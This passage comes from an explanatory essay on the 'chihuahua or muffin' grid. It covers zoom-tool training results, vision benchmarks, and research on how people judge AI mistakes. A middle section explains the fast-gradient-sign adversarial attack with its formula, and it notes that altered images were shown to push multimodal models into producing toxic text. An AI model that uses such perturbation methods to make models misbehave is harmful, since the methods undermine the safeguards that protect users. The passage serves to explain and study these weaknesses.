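If the explanation is equally probable with both crops, the zoom made no difference and the reward is zero. If the explanation would be very improbable with the decoy, the reward approaches $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Early in training the decoys don't overlap with the real crop, but later they overlap increasingly, so the model has to choose its rectangle more precisely.

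This method did best on average across four general benchmarks, but the simple bonus did as well or better on the muffins. On the 16 by 16 grids, the version with the new reward scored 78.25% at naming a cell, about the same as the 77.5% in the table, but it found the muffin only 24.25% of the time, compared with 34.0%.

Zooming accounts for only part of the improvement over the original model. On the 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids, further training without a zoom tool produced most of the gain. On the 16 by 16 grids, however, zooming raised the score for naming a cell by almost 14 points and doubled the share of muffins found. Zooming helped most when the crop reliably covered the target cell, even if it included parts of neighbouring cells.

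Training lowered scores on single pictures. Helm and Gurevych examined 100 of the largest pictures and found that the version with their new reward almost always zoomed in on the number printed in the corner, which was no help in identifying the animal or the muffin. This can't fully explain the drop, because the score of the model trained without a zoom tool fell just as far, from 89.5% to 72.75%.

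Mini o3, a model from another group, could zoom more times, up to 32, but still found the muffin in only 19.88% of the 16 by 16 grids. Helm and Gurevych concluded that models of this size and generation couldn't search usefully in several steps, but that larger or later ones might.

### What is known about leading models

Helm and Gurevych tested only small open models on the chihuahua and muffin images, and nobody appears to have published scores for a leading model from 2025 or 2026 on their dataset or on Zack's original grid. Results on related tasks give some idea of how well such models handle grids with many cells.

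*Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could report the layout of a grid. For the open models, the researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct the layout directly from the vision encoder's output. If that network succeeds where the model's written answer fails, the encoder captured the layout and the model lost it later. The same method could show why a model mislabels muffins in a crowded grid.

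*Benchmark Results*, a developer's report on jigsaw puzzles, gives scores for the same two models. With nine-piece puzzles, GPT-5.2 put 96.7% of the pieces in the right place and solved 95% of the puzzles. With sixteen pieces, it placed 76.9% correctly and solved 40% of the puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro placed 71.9% correctly and solved 25%. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 25-piece puzzles.

These scores also show that a model's errors can be far from independent. GPT-5.2 placed 76.9% of pieces correctly and solved 40% of the sixteen-piece puzzles, but if its errors were independent, it would have solved only about 1.5%. This is partly because a misplaced piece in a jigsaw takes another piece's spot and so causes a second error, which doesn't happen when a model labels dogs and muffins. The developer used only 20 pictures for each size and ran both models at a low reasoning setting. Newer models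 have since replaced them, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

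## What the picture leads people to believe about AI's errors (2017 to 2026)

Far more people have probably seen the grid on a slide than have run a program on it, though nobody seems to have counted the talks. Yao wrote in TOPBOTS in 2017 that everyone in the AI industry, herself included, loved putting it in presentations, but that she hadn't seen anyone answer rigorously how well AI could do on it. In the slides and articles that survive online, people used these pictures to argue for quite different things.

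### What speakers and teachers used it to show

Yangyan Li used the series to show that computers were winning. Li's undated lecture slides, *A Brief Introduction to Deep Learning*, which Tel Aviv University hosts, open by asking how to crack a puzzle, apparently a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. Seven look-alike pairs follow, including chihuahua or muffin and barn owl or apple. The next slide reads "But, we human actually lose!" and links to a demonstration with pictures from the ImageNet contest.

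Li had some evidence for this. In 2014, the researcher Andrej Karpathy labelled 1,500 of the contest's pictures himself, with five guesses per picture, and got 5.1% wrong. He often confused similar breeds of dog. That year's best network got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong, and in 2015 a Microsoft network reduced the contest's error rate to 3.6%.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Higgins, 2019), a conference talk for doctors, ended with a slide headed "Challenges" that showed Zack's "shiba inu or toasted marshmallow", a picture from the same series as the chihuahua grid. Higgins gives no reason for it on the slides. Earlier in the talk, Higgins had warned about edge cases, which are cases missing from the training data. One example was a set of genetic risk models for bowel disease that were developed on people of European descent and failed completely in Asia. The dog was probably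 a light-hearted reminder of that warning.

Writers for a general audience have mostly used the grid to introduce computer vision or to warn about AI's errors. The tutorial *How to teach computer to recognize dogs and cakes from images?* opens with a muffin pun on Hamlet. Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a software company's blog post, moves from the joke to healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong answer about a customer's vulnerability would be "not so funny". Such an error would be serious, but a mistake on a hand-picked photograph doesn't show how often a program misjudges customers.

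### Three lessons that don't fit together

People have drawn three lessons from these pictures. Yao's lesson was that machines fail at things a small child can do. Others hold that programs that learn from examples succeed where hand-written rules would fail. Li's lesson was that some pictures are hard for anyone. Li's and Yao's lessons conflict, because failing on pictures that are hard for anyone does not show that a machine is worse than a child.

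The lesson about children has the weakest evidence. Amazon's service sorted all sixteen pictures correctly into dogs and food in 2017, and no one tested any children. *Seeing like a neural network*, a pnote.eu newsletter article that uses the grid this way, is inconsistent about how hard the pictures are to tell apart. It describes chihuahuas and muffins as deceptively similar, then a few lines later invites readers to marvel at how easily they can tell blueberries from a chihuahua's eyes.

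The lesson about learning is sound, and the grid illustrates it well. If a programmer writes a rule that a tan disc with three dark round spots is a dog's face, the rule also fits many muffins. Requiring two spots to be level, with the third below them, excludes most muffins but also excludes a dog with a tilted head. Each fix creates new exceptions. Krishna (2026) made the same point in a University of Washington lecture, noting that a programmer can write down a procedure for sorting a list but has no obvious way to write one for recognising a cat.

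According to pnote.eu, the solution was to stop designing the filters by hand and let the network learn them from labelled pictures. The article cites a 2013 study by Matt Zeiler and Rob Fergus of what such a network had learned. The network's first layer responded to edges and gradients, its second to stripes and circles, and its fifth to whole objects such as dogs and bicycle wheels.

But a network can learn the wrong patterns. Higgins described a program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its strongest clues was the word "Portable" on the image, which marked the type of machine. Hospital inpatients are more likely to have pneumonia, so the label helped the program guess correctly without any information about the lungs.

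Li's lesson is partly right. The grid is hard for people at a glance, and blurring it makes it harder. But Li also concluded that any picture that is hard for bots must be hard for people too, which adversarial examples disprove.

### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published in 2014. An ImageNet classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with a confidence score of 57.7%. After they added a faint pattern to the photograph, the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%, although the two versions look identical to a person.

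They computed the pattern from the network itself. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the penalty for wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues left the weights alone and adjusted the picture to increase the penalty:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of numbers, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the weights and $J$ is the penalty. For each number in the picture, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering that number increases the penalty. Every number then moves in that direction by the same small amount $\epsilon$, which was 0.007 for the panda.

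Such a small change can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If all the changes push the total the same way, the total shifts by $\epsilon$ times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, the shift is about 1,054 times the average size of a weight, even though no single pixel has changed visibly.

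Nobody altered the photographs in Zack's grid, and people also hesitate over them, so it lacks both of the features that make the panda striking. Wang's shuffled grid of 2023 was closer to a test of brittleness, because rearranging the cells makes little difference to a person.

The classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled is now only of historical interest, but its weakness carried over to newer systems. Training a network on altered pictures, which Goodfellow's group also tried, makes it more resistant but not immune. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that altered pictures could make multimodal models produce toxic text.

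### Unaltered photographs that fooled classifiers

Classifiers of that period also failed on many ordinary photographs that were easy for people. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many pictures and discarded those that a standard network labelled correctly. They kept 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's categories and named the collection ImageNet-A. The network labelled a dragonfly in one photograph as a manhole cover, with 99% confidence. A different network, which was not used to select the photographs, labelled only about 2% of them correctly.

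Hendrycks and colleagues kept photographs that confused a program, whereas Zack kept ones that confused a person. ImageNet-A is therefore much better evidence that classifiers failed where people succeeded. But like a score on the grid, its 2% score doesn't measure how often classifiers err on everyday pictures, because the selection removed the easy ones.

ImageNet-A soon became easier for AI models. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures and their captions, scored 77.1% on it. An older network scored only 2.7%, although both scored 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Much of the older networks' weakness therefore came from how they had learned, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reveal it.

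### How people judge an AI by its mistakes

No one appears to have published an experiment that showed people the grid and then measured what they believed about AI. Any claim about the grid's effect on audiences therefore has to rely on studies of other AI mistakes.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) tested how well people could predict whether "Vicki", a program that answered questions about photographs, would answer particular questions correctly. Researchers told participants only that Vicki was an AI trained for this task. An answer counted as correct if it matched at least three of ten human answers. When successes and failures had equal weight, participants' predictions were right 54.24% of the time, compared with 50% for always predicting success. Participants quite often expected Vicki to get counting questions right, although progress on questions with numerical answers had stalled.

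If people have such a poor idea of where a program will fail, a memorable mistake could influence them a great deal. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), with five experiments on forecasting. In a typical one, participants predicted how well business students would do. First, some saw how a statistical model's forecasts compared with the real results, some saw how their own forecasts turned out, some saw both, and some saw neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

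People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. This fits the worry that a slide of funny errors makes an audience too sceptical. But the participants had watched a series of forecasts with money at stake rather than seeing one funny picture, and the model was making predictions, not recognising objects.

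In *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux proposed that people project human difficulty onto AI. A person who fails at something easy will probably fail at harder things too, so people draw the same conclusion about a program. That conclusion can be wrong, because what is easy for people may not be easy for the program. In their laboratory experiments, this projection distorted participants' beliefs about AI and could lead them to make poor choices about when to use it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, potential users lost trust after answers that were less like what a person would have said, even though these answers were no more informative about the AI's quality than other answers.

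If this applies to the grid, the way a speaker introduces it will probably have a large effect on how the audience interprets an AI's mistakes. People who hear "a toddler can do this" will probably take a mistake as a sign of general incompetence, while people who have just struggled with the pictures themselves will probably give it less weight. The same habit can also make people too optimistic. Many people were amazed when GPT-4 labelled the original grid correctly in 2023, but it then failed on the shuffled one.

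Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured this kind of generalisation for language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a person or a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations for another. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, then compared people's expectations with what the models got right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have trusted them with, because people were also confident in them on questions they got wrong.

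These experiments used forecasts, text and advice, so applying their results to look-alike photographs is a guess. It is reasonable to guess that the effect runs in the same direction, since the studies all found that people read too much into single answers, but the results give no basis for estimating its size.

### What current models still get wrong

In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the most direct recent test of the belief that AI fails at easy things. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, some with pictures and some with only text. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

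The researchers first collected widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes. They then wrote new seed questions, each the basis for a family of four closely related questions, and kept only seeds that were simple to explain, easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They called this last quality "shock value". Dreyfuss and Raux found much the same quality misleading, so people tend to read too much into a single failure of the kind this exam tests.

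Each seed also had to draw at least one wrong answer in twenty attempts, four by each of five models, in May and June 2026. Because every family came from such a seed, the exam is probably harder than a random sample of easy questions, and its error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use.

Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they reached 100% on the families of question variants. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and all variants of a question, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models' scores fell much further. One of these models solved nearly every family at least once but was consistent on only 18.6% of them.

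Some drop of this kind is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent questions gets all four right only about 89% of the time. The lower score therefore isn't evidence of a separate defect, but it is more useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every answer.

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, not 73% of all answers. If that share held for a model that answers 97% of the questions correctly, about two in a hundred of its answers would be visual mistakes. Extra reasoning before answering often fixes errors on text and symbols, but it helped far less with pictures.

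The old picture therefore leads people in 2026 to underestimate how well the best models handle easy questions. It was already unfair to Amazon's service in 2017. But the people it made vaguely distrustful of computer vision were not entirely wrong, because most of the elementary mistakes still occur in vision.

Other tests from 2026 show how uneven this ability is. *HumanSightBench* has 2,876 short-answer questions in seven categories, from reading text to tracking objects. It argues that researchers should confirm that people can solve a question, regardless of how models do on it. It also excludes ambiguous questions, so that an error is more likely to reflect a failure of perception than a misunderstanding. Zack's pictures would have been poor candidates, since she chose them for their ambiguity. *HumanSightBench* found that current models still had consistent weaknesses on tasks that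 were easy for people.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported far worse results. It tested six leading models in July on 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, with nine correct answers (10.6%), but scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have since come out, and five items are too few to rank models on any single task, but chance can't explain such a large gap between models and people.

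Several of the tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* involve counting, which requires a model to search the whole picture without missing anything or counting anything twice. Recognising a dog's face in a tight crop doesn't require such a search. When asked to count connected components, four of the six models got none of the five items right and the other two got one each, while people averaged 4.7. In 2017, the participants in *It Takes Two to Tango* had expected Vicki to do well at counting.
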